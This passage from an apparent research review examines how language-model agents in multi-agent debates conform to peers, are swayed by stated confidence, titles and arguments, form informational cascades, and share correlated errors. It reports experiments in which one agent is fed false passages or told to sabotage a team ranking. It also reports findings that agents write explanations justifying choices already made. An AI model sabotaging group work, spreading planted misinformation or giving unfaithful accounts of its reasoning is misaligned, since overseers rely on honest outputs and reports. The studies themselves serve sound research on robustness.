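Compared with the split group, unanimous wrong peers added 47 percentage points of harmful flips, while unanimous right peers added only 19 points of beneficial ones. But the split group favored the right answer, which had three supporters while each wrong answer had one. This probably kept its harmful flips low and its beneficial flips high. The gap is smaller when only the unanimous groups are compared, with 62.9% harmful flips against 51.5% beneficial ones. Three of the four models were easier to mislead than to correct. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which followed unanimous wrong peers 95.5% of the time when it was right, and unanimous right peers 98.2% of the time when it was wrong.

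Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder, and that its peers gave no reasons that might have helped the model solve them.

Hao and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o. Agents that started out wrong and had at least one right peer switched to the right answer more often than agents that started out right switched to a wrong one. The difference was 8.75 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. The peers were copies of the same model, so if one had the right answer, the question was probably within GPT-4o's ability. That wasn't necessarily true of Qu and colleagues' scripted peers. An agent's openness to correction may therefore depend partly on whether it can recognize the right answer.

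Reasoning made models less likely to change their answers, whether the change was harmful or beneficial. When Qu and colleagues asked models to think step by step, harmful flips under unanimously wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Asking them to reflect on their answer after reading their peers' answers lowered harmful flips to 41.2%, and lowered beneficial flips under unanimously right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved the conformity rate, but the peers in their main test were always wrong, so the drop could partly be the same general reluctance to change.

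### Agreement without confidence

A group can become unanimous while its members become less sure. Qu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after reading their peers' responses. Models that changed their answer after seeing unanimous peers reported slightly lower confidence than models that changed it after seeing a split group. A system that used the share of the vote as its confidence would report 100% for the unanimous group, even though the members' own ratings would show some doubt.

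Conformity also removes a warning that a question is hard, because wrong answers are no longer scattered over several options. When all six peers agreed on a single wrong answer, 56.8% of Qu and colleagues' models that had started out wrong switched to it. The models were no more accurate than before, but more of them now gave the same wrong answer.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that models conform more when they are less certain of their own answer. This is consistent with the higher conformity rates on hard tasks in Soffer and colleagues' experiment and with the frontier models' shifts towards words they already found plausible.

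In practice, however, an agent's initial confidence only weakly predicts whether it will switch answers. Hao and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities and found only modest differences between agents that kept their answer and agents that switched. The number of peers behind each answer predicted harmful flips better than confidence did. Even a statistical model that combined nine pieces of information from before the exchange predicted them with an AUROC of only 0.661.

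Confidence protects right answers only if agents are more confident when they are right. Vamosi's models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and agents like that would hold on to their wrong answers as firmly as their right ones. In the Suez example, B and C are right but unsure, so they are more likely than A to change their answers.

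## Persuasion by one confident agent

One agent persuades another when the content or manner of its message changes the other's answer. In the Suez debate, A is outnumbered from the start, yet B changes its answer after reading a single message from A. Several features of that message could have persuaded B, including the stated 95% confidence, the tone and the explanation. These features tend to occur together in live debates, so to find out which one matters, an experimenter has to write the peer's message and change one feature while keeping the others fixed.

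| Feature | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "60%" becomes "95%" | Answer, wording and reasons |
| Assured wording | "I'm guessing" becomes "I'm certain" | Answer, number and length |
| Quality of argument | A sound argument replaces a flawed one, or none | Answer, tone and length |
| Persistence | The agent repeats its answer over more turns | Answer and reasons |
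| Speaking position | The message comes last instead of first | The whole message |
| Claimed expertise | The label "professor" replaces "member of the public" | The whole message |

Researchers can't measure the effect of stated confidence from ordinary debate logs, because agents' stated confidence barely varies. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents gave an average confidence of 99.45% for right answers and 97.20% for wrong ones. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tested agents under pressure from a user, stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99, even for wrong answers.

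### Does sounding sure persuade other agents?

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of competence. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) cites research going back to Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) on how confident people sway group decisions, especially when the others are uncertain. Language models may have learned the same tendency from human text. Most explanations of how overconfidence spreads assume that stated confidence makes a peer more persuasive, but few experiments hold the peer's answer fixed and vary only its stated confidence.

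*Herd Behavior* reports that agents switch answers most when they are unsure and perceive their peer as confident. It defines "perceived confidence" as the probability that the receiving agent assigned to the peer's answer before reading it. Agents switched 48% of the time when the peer gave their own second choice, compared with 29% when the peer gave the answer they found least likely. This shows that agents are more easily persuaded by answers they already find plausible, whatever confidence the peer expresses.

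Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed them a second model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The second model was fictional, so they could pair any answer with any accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure should drop to 63% when a second model with 70% accuracy disagrees, and rise to 90% when the second model agrees. Compared with this rule, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave far too much weight to disagreement relative to agreement.

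Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often when the prompt showed its first answer (13.1% of the time) than when the prompt hid it (32.5%). Debate prompts usually show agents their earlier answers, which should make the agents harder to persuade.

The prompt in this experiment gave the adviser's accuracy as a fact, and a model should trust an adviser with 90% accuracy more than one with 60%. A peer's claim to be 90% sure is much weaker evidence, because agents say this about almost everything.

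Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, came closer to isolating confidence by changing only the wording of a message. Eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters each, started with a stated belief in a claim, such as 35% that goldfish have a three-second memory. They then read another participant's estimate, perhaps 80%, and gave an updated figure. The estimate was the same in every version of the message. One version gave only the estimate, one described the participant as highly confident and "certain", one described it as unsure and "just guessing", and one added neutral words to check whether length mattered.

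The wording of a message affected how much most models changed their beliefs, and length alone did not explain the effect. But assured wording was not reliably more persuasive. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents in which every message had the same style. For seven of the eight models, groups ended up believing the claims less after assured messages than after neutral ones. For six models, the same was true of hesitant messages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average final belief was 54% after neutral messages, 35% after assured ones and 49% after hesitant ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 90% after neutral messages and 95% after assured ones.

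These figures measure a group's belief in a claim rather than how persuasive a single message is. The estimate is also itself a level of confidence, so "I'm certain about this one. It is 20%" expresses strong confidence that a claim is probably false. None of the simulated groups matched the Suez example, which has one confident agent among hesitant ones. Whether an agent can persuade others just by sounding sure therefore remains an open question, even for small models.

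### Reasons, track records and titles

The evidence that reasons persuade is stronger. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) took debates in which a peer disagreed with an agent and showed the agent only part of the peer's message. They measured the odds that the agent would give the peer's answer rather than its own previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied these odds by 1.8, and the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by 3.7. The reasoning probably revealed the answer in many cases, so the 3.7 figure may include some of the answer's own effect.

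Plausible reasoning can persuade an agent even when it is wrong, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Agents may also not examine the reasoning for long. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. When agents reconsidered without reading any peer messages, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. The explanation an agent writes after changing its mind may therefore often justify a choice it has already made.

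Batra and colleagues also described the peer as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of persuasion by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the title from member of the public to professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description, which is sensible if the descriptions are true.

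Titles can still matter when agents have no track record to go by. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, agents answering graduate-level science questions switched answers 72% of the time when the peer claimed expertise in the subject and 46% when it claimed expertise in another. When Qu and colleagues gave a role such as "team leader" to one of six peers whose answers were split, harmful flips rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and beneficial flips fell from 32.7% to 30.4%.

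### Persistence

When one agent keeps arguing, another can lose confidence before it changes its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs? (2026)* tracked models' stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 over several rounds of persuasion. Models that eventually gave in first became steadily less confident, and models that started with lower confidence were more likely to give in.

Asking for a confidence rating made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant to persuasion in every test, by 6.3 to 24.8 percentage points. In people, by contrast, repeatedly stating an attitude tends to strengthen it. A developer who asks agents to report their confidence so that others can weigh their answers may make those agents easier to persuade.

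Dhayalkar simulated persistence by fixing some agents' belief in a claim at 95%. Even when these stubborn agents made up 10% of the group, they moved the average belief by at most 15 percentage points. They mostly prevented agreement, and with Llama-3.1-8B the share of simulations that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. Each agent read one random neighbour per round, so it encountered a stubborn agent only about a tenth of the time, whereas in a three-agent debate the others read the stubborn one every round.

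### One misinformed agent among three

Groups of three agents usually settle on the answer that most of them started with. When Batra and colleagues' agents started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, they chose the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so they adopted the lone agent's answer in at most 27% of these cases.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one, two or all three agents in a debate a false passage that supported a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable. The agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, and none had instructions to deceive. The questions covered common sense, facts and moral judgment.

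The false passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by at most 6. For the debates, Becker and colleagues kept only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as supporting the wrong answer. These passages were also the most misleading, so the effect in the debates is probably larger than that of ordinary misinformation.

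Debate can look robust simply because two uninformed agents outvote one misinformed agent. To separate this effect from any benefit of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared debates with a majority vote over three independent answers from the same model. The same number of copies read the false passage in both setups. The debates ended either in a vote or with the last speaker's answer.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly more accurate than the matched vote. On moral questions, debates that ended in a vote were 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the matched vote when it ended in a vote and up to 29 when the last speaker decided. It helped GLM and GPT-OSS on all three tasks, but it helped Llama only on moral questions and, when all three agents were misinformed, on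 factual ones. A debate among three misinformed agents was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single uninformed agent. When no agent had read a false passage, debate and the vote were about equally accurate.

Uninformed agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer more often than to an uninformed peer's because it disagreed with them more often, not because it was more persuasive. It held a different answer from a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Each debate had 0.17 to 0.53 switches to its answer, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 to an uninformed peer's. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it was no more likely to switch if that agent was misinformed. Between the first two turns it was less likely to, partly because an uninformed peer usually had the right answer.

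Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of the time) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). If the last speaker decided the group's answer, a misinformed agent speaking last could also determine that answer without persuading anyone.

Some of this effect may come from which peers still disagreed with the misinformed agent. The speaking order was the same in every turn, so a peer that spoke after the misinformed agent and still disagreed had probably already read and rejected its answer. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, moving a message within the prompt hardly changed its influence, but labelling it as the agent's own previous answer multiplied the odds of that answer by 2.1 to 3.7.

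Becker and colleagues didn't vary how sure the agents sounded, so their results show that a wrong answer can spread without any special display of confidence. Overconfidence could still contribute by making an agent hold on to its answer, which would give its peers more chances to switch.

A correctly informed agent can also improve a group's accuracy. On the commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions and absent there for GLM. The other agents in these groups were uninformed, but agents that have read a false passage seem harder to persuade. In five-agent debates, 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one by their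 last turn.

Becker and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. It did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy.

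### Do groups follow their most competent member?

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups recognise their best member and defer to it. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In some experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a disaster, such as a yacht fire. One agent received experts' reasoning about the items, and in some runs the others' prompts identified this agent.

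On the yacht task, the teams' rankings had 55.6% more error than the expert's own when the other agents didn't know who the expert was, and 58.6% more when they did. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert. In the transcripts, the other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. On two of the three tasks, teams that deferred to the expert did better and teams that compromised did worse. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant.

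The teams' tendency to compromise also protected them from a saboteur. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to spoil the result, the team's performance barely fell. Rankings make compromise easy because an item can move halfway up the list. This protection may not extend to multiple-choice questions, which have no halfway answer.

Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, drawn from models ranging in strength from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the score a team would get if it followed a correct member whenever it had one.

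| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail mainly because they do not use their members' expertise, even when they know who has it. The ranking tasks support this, but the benchmarks support it less well. Naming the best-placed member for each question closed more than half of the gap on three of the five benchmarks and lifted the team above the best single model on four. The paper's headline shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% applies to teams that did not know who the expert was. It is also measured against a demanding standard, since a member can be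 right by luck.

Real teams usually aren't told which agent is the expert, and stated confidence is a poor guide when agents are almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) notes that the accuracy losses in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* could occur even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

### Persuasion also corrects mistakes

Agents that never gave way would gain nothing from a debate, so being open to persuasion is not a fault in itself. Suppose an agent is right with probability a before reading its peers, then abandons right answers at rate h and corrects wrong ones at rate b. Its accuracy changes by

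(1 − a)b − ah.

An agent that is right half the time benefits whenever b is larger than h. At 70% accuracy, b must be more than 2.3 times h, and at 90%, more than nine times. A more accurate agent has more right answers to lose, so it needs to be much better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how often an agent endorsed false claims on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The rate was 14.2% without peers, 9.0% after the agent read only correct peers and 32.6% after it read only wrong ones. Wrong peers raised the rate by 18.4 percentage points, while correct peers lowered it by only 5.2. But correct peers removed 37% of the errors, and wrong peers introduced errors into only 21% of the answers that had been free of them. On these figures, reading unanimous peers would lower the rate as long as they were wrong less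 than 22% of the time.

Prompts can make agents more or less agreeable, but that doesn't necessarily help them choose whom to believe. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines eight levels of agreeableness, from an agent that readily disagrees to one that seeks harmony even when that makes it less accurate. Cho and colleagues found that prompting had little effect on how often agents followed their peers.

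Live debates have improved accuracy only slightly. After three rounds, Batra and colleagues' groups of Qwen or Gemma agents were about 1.2 points more accurate than their initial majority vote. Llama groups gained 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. All three agents in a group also gave the same wrong answer more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

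## How overstated confidence tips a vote, a sequence or a debate

Few experiments vary stated confidence alone, but mathematical models can show how much harm overstated confidence could do if agents took it at face value. The harm depends on whether the agents vote, answer one after another, or debate. The worked examples below are calculations that apply standard models to made-up numbers.

### Weighted votes

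Suppose several agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, both answers are equally likely in advance, and agent i is right with probability pᵢ. If "yes" is correct, the probability of the votes that came in is the product of pᵢ for everyone who voted yes and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who voted no. If "no" is correct, the two factors swap places. Dividing one product by the other shows that "yes" is the better bet when

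∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the yes voters > ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the no voters.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule gives each agent a vote of weight

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and picks the answer with the larger total. This quantity is the log-odds of the agent being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the theorem and refer readers to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) for a proof. In one of their examples, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best member alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and lets the other three settle it when they don't.

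The rule needs each agent's true accuracy. If a developer uses stated confidence instead, one overconfident agent can outvote several others. An agent that gives the wrong answer with 95% confidence gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Seven agents that give the right answer with 60% confidence get 0.405 each, for a total of 2.84, and lose. If the confident agent is right only 70% of the time, its weight should be 0.85, and three agents at 60% can outvote it.

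The table shows how much accuracy a group of that agent and seven others that are right 60% of the time loses this way over many questions.

| How the script weights the votes | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| By true accuracy | 75.9% |
| One vote each, with a coin toss for ties | 73.4% |
| By stated confidence (95% for one agent, 60% for the rest) | 70.0% |

In the last row, the confident agent outweighs all the others combined, so the group is exactly as accurate as that agent alone.

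Log-odds weights have no upper limit. It takes eight agents at 60% to outvote one at 95%, 12 to outvote one at 99%, and 18 to outvote one at 99.9%. No number of agents can outvote one that states 100%, as Qwen3 did in one of Vamosi's debates. A cruder rule that uses the stated percentage itself as the weight reduces the damage from overstated confidence, because two agents at 60% outweigh one at 95%. That rule is worse than log-odds when agents are calibrated but safer when they aren't.

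In the Suez example, the wrong date won narrowly under the cruder rule, 0.95 to 0.90. Log-odds weights widen the gap. If there are K equally likely answers and wrong votes are spread evenly over the others, a vote with confidence p has weight ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With ten possible years, A's vote for 1859 weighs 5.14, while B's and C's votes for 1869 weigh 2.00 each.

Overconfidence does no harm to a weighted vote if equally accurate agents all overstate their confidence to the same figure, because their weights are then equal and the result is an ordinary majority vote. Agents' stated confidence barely varies, but small differences near 100% produce large differences in weight. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents averaged 99.45% confidence in right answers and 97.20% in wrong ones, which correspond to weights of 5.20 and 3.55, a difference that favours the right answers. But an agent that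 states 99% confidence when its peers state 95% gains as much weight as one that moves from 50% to 84%, and it may have no better reason for its confidence than they do.

### Sequences and informational cascades

Agents sometimes answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers before giving its own. The standard model of this comes from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people deciding whether to adopt something. Each person has a private piece of evidence that is right with probability p, and sees the decisions of everyone ahead but not their evidence. An informational cascade starts when it becomes rational for a person to ignore their own evidence and follow the others. That person's decision then gives later people no new information, so the next person is in the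 same position and does the same.

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in this way, and each one's private evidence is right 70% of the time:

1. The first agent goes with its evidence.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's evidence from its answer. If its own evidence agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two pieces cancel out, and it is at 50%. Assume that it then goes with its own evidence.
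3. If the first two agents gave the same answer, the third agent follows them whatever its own evidence, because it has at most one piece of evidence against two. A cascade has started.
4. If the first two gave different answers, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

Each pair of agents agrees on the right answer with probability 0.49 and on the wrong one with probability 0.09. If the two disagree, the process starts again. The sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. A majority vote of nine independent agents is wrong 9.9% of the time, and a vote of five 16.3%, so a sequence of a hundred agents is only about as accurate as a vote of five.

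How often a sequence settles on the wrong answer depends on what agents do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, so a second agent with contrary evidence has a 50% chance of copying the first. The sequence then settles on the wrong answer 24.7% of the time. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that its examples use different conventions for ties.

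Now suppose the first agent states 95% confidence, though its evidence is no better than anyone else's. A second agent with contrary evidence weighs the first agent's odds of 19 to 1 against its own 2.33 to 1 and concludes that the first agent is 89% likely to be right. It therefore gives the first agent's answer whatever its own evidence, and so does every later agent. The sequence is wrong whenever the first agent is, which is 30% of the time.

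Even a claim of 71% would have the same effect, because it slightly outweighs contrary evidence that is right 70% of the time. A larger exaggeration makes the error harder to overturn. In an ordinary cascade, two matching answers justify 84% confidence, so a later agent whose evidence is 90% reliable would disagree with the group. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. But if the first agent claimed 95%, even that later agent would follow it.

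Agents could recover from the error if they passed on their evidence as well as their answers. Contrary evidence would then accumulate and outweigh the 95% claim once there were four more pieces of 70% evidence against it than for it. Agents in a debate usually read each other's reasons, so the cascade model fits best where agents see only answers, scores or vote counts.

### Herding among language models

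*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that agents learning from each other's actions by Bayes' rule eventually all take the same action, whatever their private observations. The theorem covers a mathematical model of language model agents, and real agents may not follow Bayes' rule.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested real models by adapting the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, each agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents acted one at a time, and in some runs each could see how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of those runs, the list also put the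 most recommended songs first.

The experiment covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 12,960 agents each. Showing the counts changed which songs every model recommended. It also made the results less predictable, so separate runs with the same model and the same songs produced different favourites. For all 13 models, when the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

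Human listeners showed some of the same effects, but in 15 of the 16 Music Lab runs with visible counts, their later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than their earlier ones did. The language models' recommendations moved towards independent appeal in some runs and away from it in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list put popular songs first.

More capable models herded less. When popular songs came first, GPT-5's choices shifted about as much as people's did, while Gemma 3 4B's shifted more than eight times as much. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general capability score and the size of the shift was −0.85.

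Songs have no right answer, and the agents didn't state any confidence, so the experiment shows that cascades happen but not how often they lead to errors. The comparison with people is also loose because the human participants, unlike the agents, listened to the songs and chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could rule out these differences as the explanation.

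*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite trend with model size. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. Strong models may reach the same answer separately, so high agreement doesn't prove that agents follow each other. Hashemi and colleagues' runs without counts provide the comparison needed to distinguish these explanations.

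### Debate as counting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models a debate as counting. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with counts of (2, 2) for the right and wrong answers is right half the time. After every round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself. These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution by adding observations to the counts.

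Suppose an agent with counts of (2, 2) reads the answer of one peer with the same counts. If the peer gives the right answer, the agent's counts become (3, 2) and its belief in the right answer rises from 50% to 60%. If the peer gives the wrong answer, the counts become (2, 3) and the belief falls to 40%. Each happens half the time, so the average belief stays at 50%.

The same holds for any starting counts. If the right answer has count a out of a total of S, and the peer is right with probability q, the expected belief after reading the peer's answer is

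(a + q) / (S + 1).

This equals the old belief, a/S, exactly when q = a/S. An agent's expected belief in the right answer therefore stays constant when its peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A classic example is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

Agents can become miscalibrated even when the average stays constant. In the example, the agent starts with 50% confidence in either answer, and it is right half the time. After reading the peer, it has 60% confidence in whichever answer the peer gave, but that answer is still right only half the time. Its Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.26. If the two agents keep sharing the same counts and one of them speaks in each round, their average confidence in the leading answer eventually approaches 69%, with a Brier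 score of 0.30, although that answer is still right only half the time. The agents become overconfident because they treat each other's answers as new evidence, even though neither ever overstates its confidence.

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks, using three patterns of communication, each with two, three and five rounds. Majority votes without debate averaged 76.9% for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama, while the best debate setups averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Debate did better than the vote on a few tasks, such as commonsense questions with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%).

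The average accuracy of individual agents reportedly stays essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts. A group's vote can still get worse, because agents that influence each other stop making independent mistakes, which a majority could outvote. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' majority vote was right 99.0% of the time before debate, but only 67.0% after five rounds in which every agent read all the others. That is below the 81.4% a single Qwen agent scored, so copying probably isn't the whole explanation, and debate seems to have made the individual agents worse at this task.

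Choi and colleagues also froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers, but it shows how much a debate could gain if agents could tell which messages to trust.

### When confidence steers the debate

Stated confidence could provide that signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the counting model so that an answer given with confidence w, between 0 and 1, adds w to the count instead of 1. They proved that when identical agents all read each other, the expected belief in the right answer never falls, and sometimes rises, if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. More precisely, the share of an agent's total confidence that goes to right answers must be at least as large as its accuracy.

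If agents are more confident when they are wrong, the effect reverses. The table shows an agent with counts of (2, 2) that reads one answer from a peer that is right half the time.

| Peer's confidence when right | Peer's confidence when wrong | Agent's belief in the right answer if the peer is right | Belief if the peer is wrong | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.513 |
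| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.565 | 0.408 | 0.487 |

One message changes the average by only about 1.3 percentage points, but the effect builds up. If two agents shared the same counts and the pattern in the last row continued indefinitely, their belief in the right answer would slowly approach zero.

In the middle row, the peer is very overconfident, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so the average belief doesn't change. The direction of the debate depends on whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Before extra training, Zhu and colleagues' models had an AUROC of 0.644 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.576 (Qwen2.5-7B) on hard questions, only somewhat better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models to state better confidence before using it in debates.

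The correlation can also be positive overall but negative for some questions. This is likely for questions about common misconceptions, because a model may have seen the wrong answer stated confidently many times. In the Suez example, A is the most confident agent and the only one that is wrong. Confidence-weighted debate would make the group's answer to that question worse even if it helped on most others.

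The proof of the theorem also has a gap, because one step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which is generally different. The condition can therefore hold while belief falls. Suppose a peer that is right half the time states a confidence of 1.0 or 0.1 equally often when it is right, and always 0.54 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is higher when it is right (0.55 against 0.54), so it meets the condition. But the average belief of an agent with counts of (2, 2) falls from 0.500 to 0.498.

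This happens because each extra bit of confidence moves the agent a little less than the one before, so a few very confident right answers don't make up for the hesitant ones. With a single peer, the exact condition is that w/(S + w) must be higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, where S is the agent's total count before it reads the answer. The difference is tiny in this example, and the theorem's conclusion holds whenever right answers consistently come with higher confidence than wrong ones.

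### Agents do more than count

In the counting model, an agent responds only to its peers' answers and how confident they were. Real agents also read arguments, and may find a mistake in them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this to the model as a "private critique", an extra set of counts that the agent produces after reading the debate. If the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's previous belief did, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises. If it favours a wrong answer, as when a plausible but false argument convinces the agent, the expected belief in the right answer falls.

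Counting alone can't explain some earlier results. Choi and colleagues extended their theorem to groups of different agents, where a collective measure of belief stays constant instead of each agent's own. In Vamosi's debates, both models ended up more accurate than either was at the start. If they had only moved towards each other's answers, their accuracy would have ended up somewhere between the two starting levels. Wu and colleagues' groups improved even more on logic puzzles, where agents can check each step of an argument.

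The counting model probably fits best when agents have little to check, as on Choi and colleagues' commonsense questions. But agents that reason well enough to recognize a right answer depend less on stated confidence, because they can judge the argument itself.

### Counting the same mistake twice

The formula for weighted votes assumes that each agent's answer is separate evidence, but agents that share a model or a source tend to make the same mistakes.

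*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with ten copies of the same model forecasting in a simulated market. The correlation between two copies' errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If N agents have errors with correlation ρ, a standard formula puts the number of independent agents they are worth at

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

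Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

The same correlation would change the weighted vote at the start of this section. If seven agents that are each right 60% of the time all agree, adding up their weights would give 94% confidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, the seven are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent agents, which justifies only about 64%. Their combined weight falls from 2.84 to 0.56, so a single independent agent that is right 70% of the time should outvote all seven. These figures are approximate because the formula is for averages, not votes.

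Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping correlated voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one voter with its own accuracy. This works well if there is little correlation between the blocs. For language models, an obvious choice would be one bloc per model or per company, but models from different companies also share mistakes:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.
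- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and that the difficulty of the questions explains little of this.
- *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77.0% of the time.

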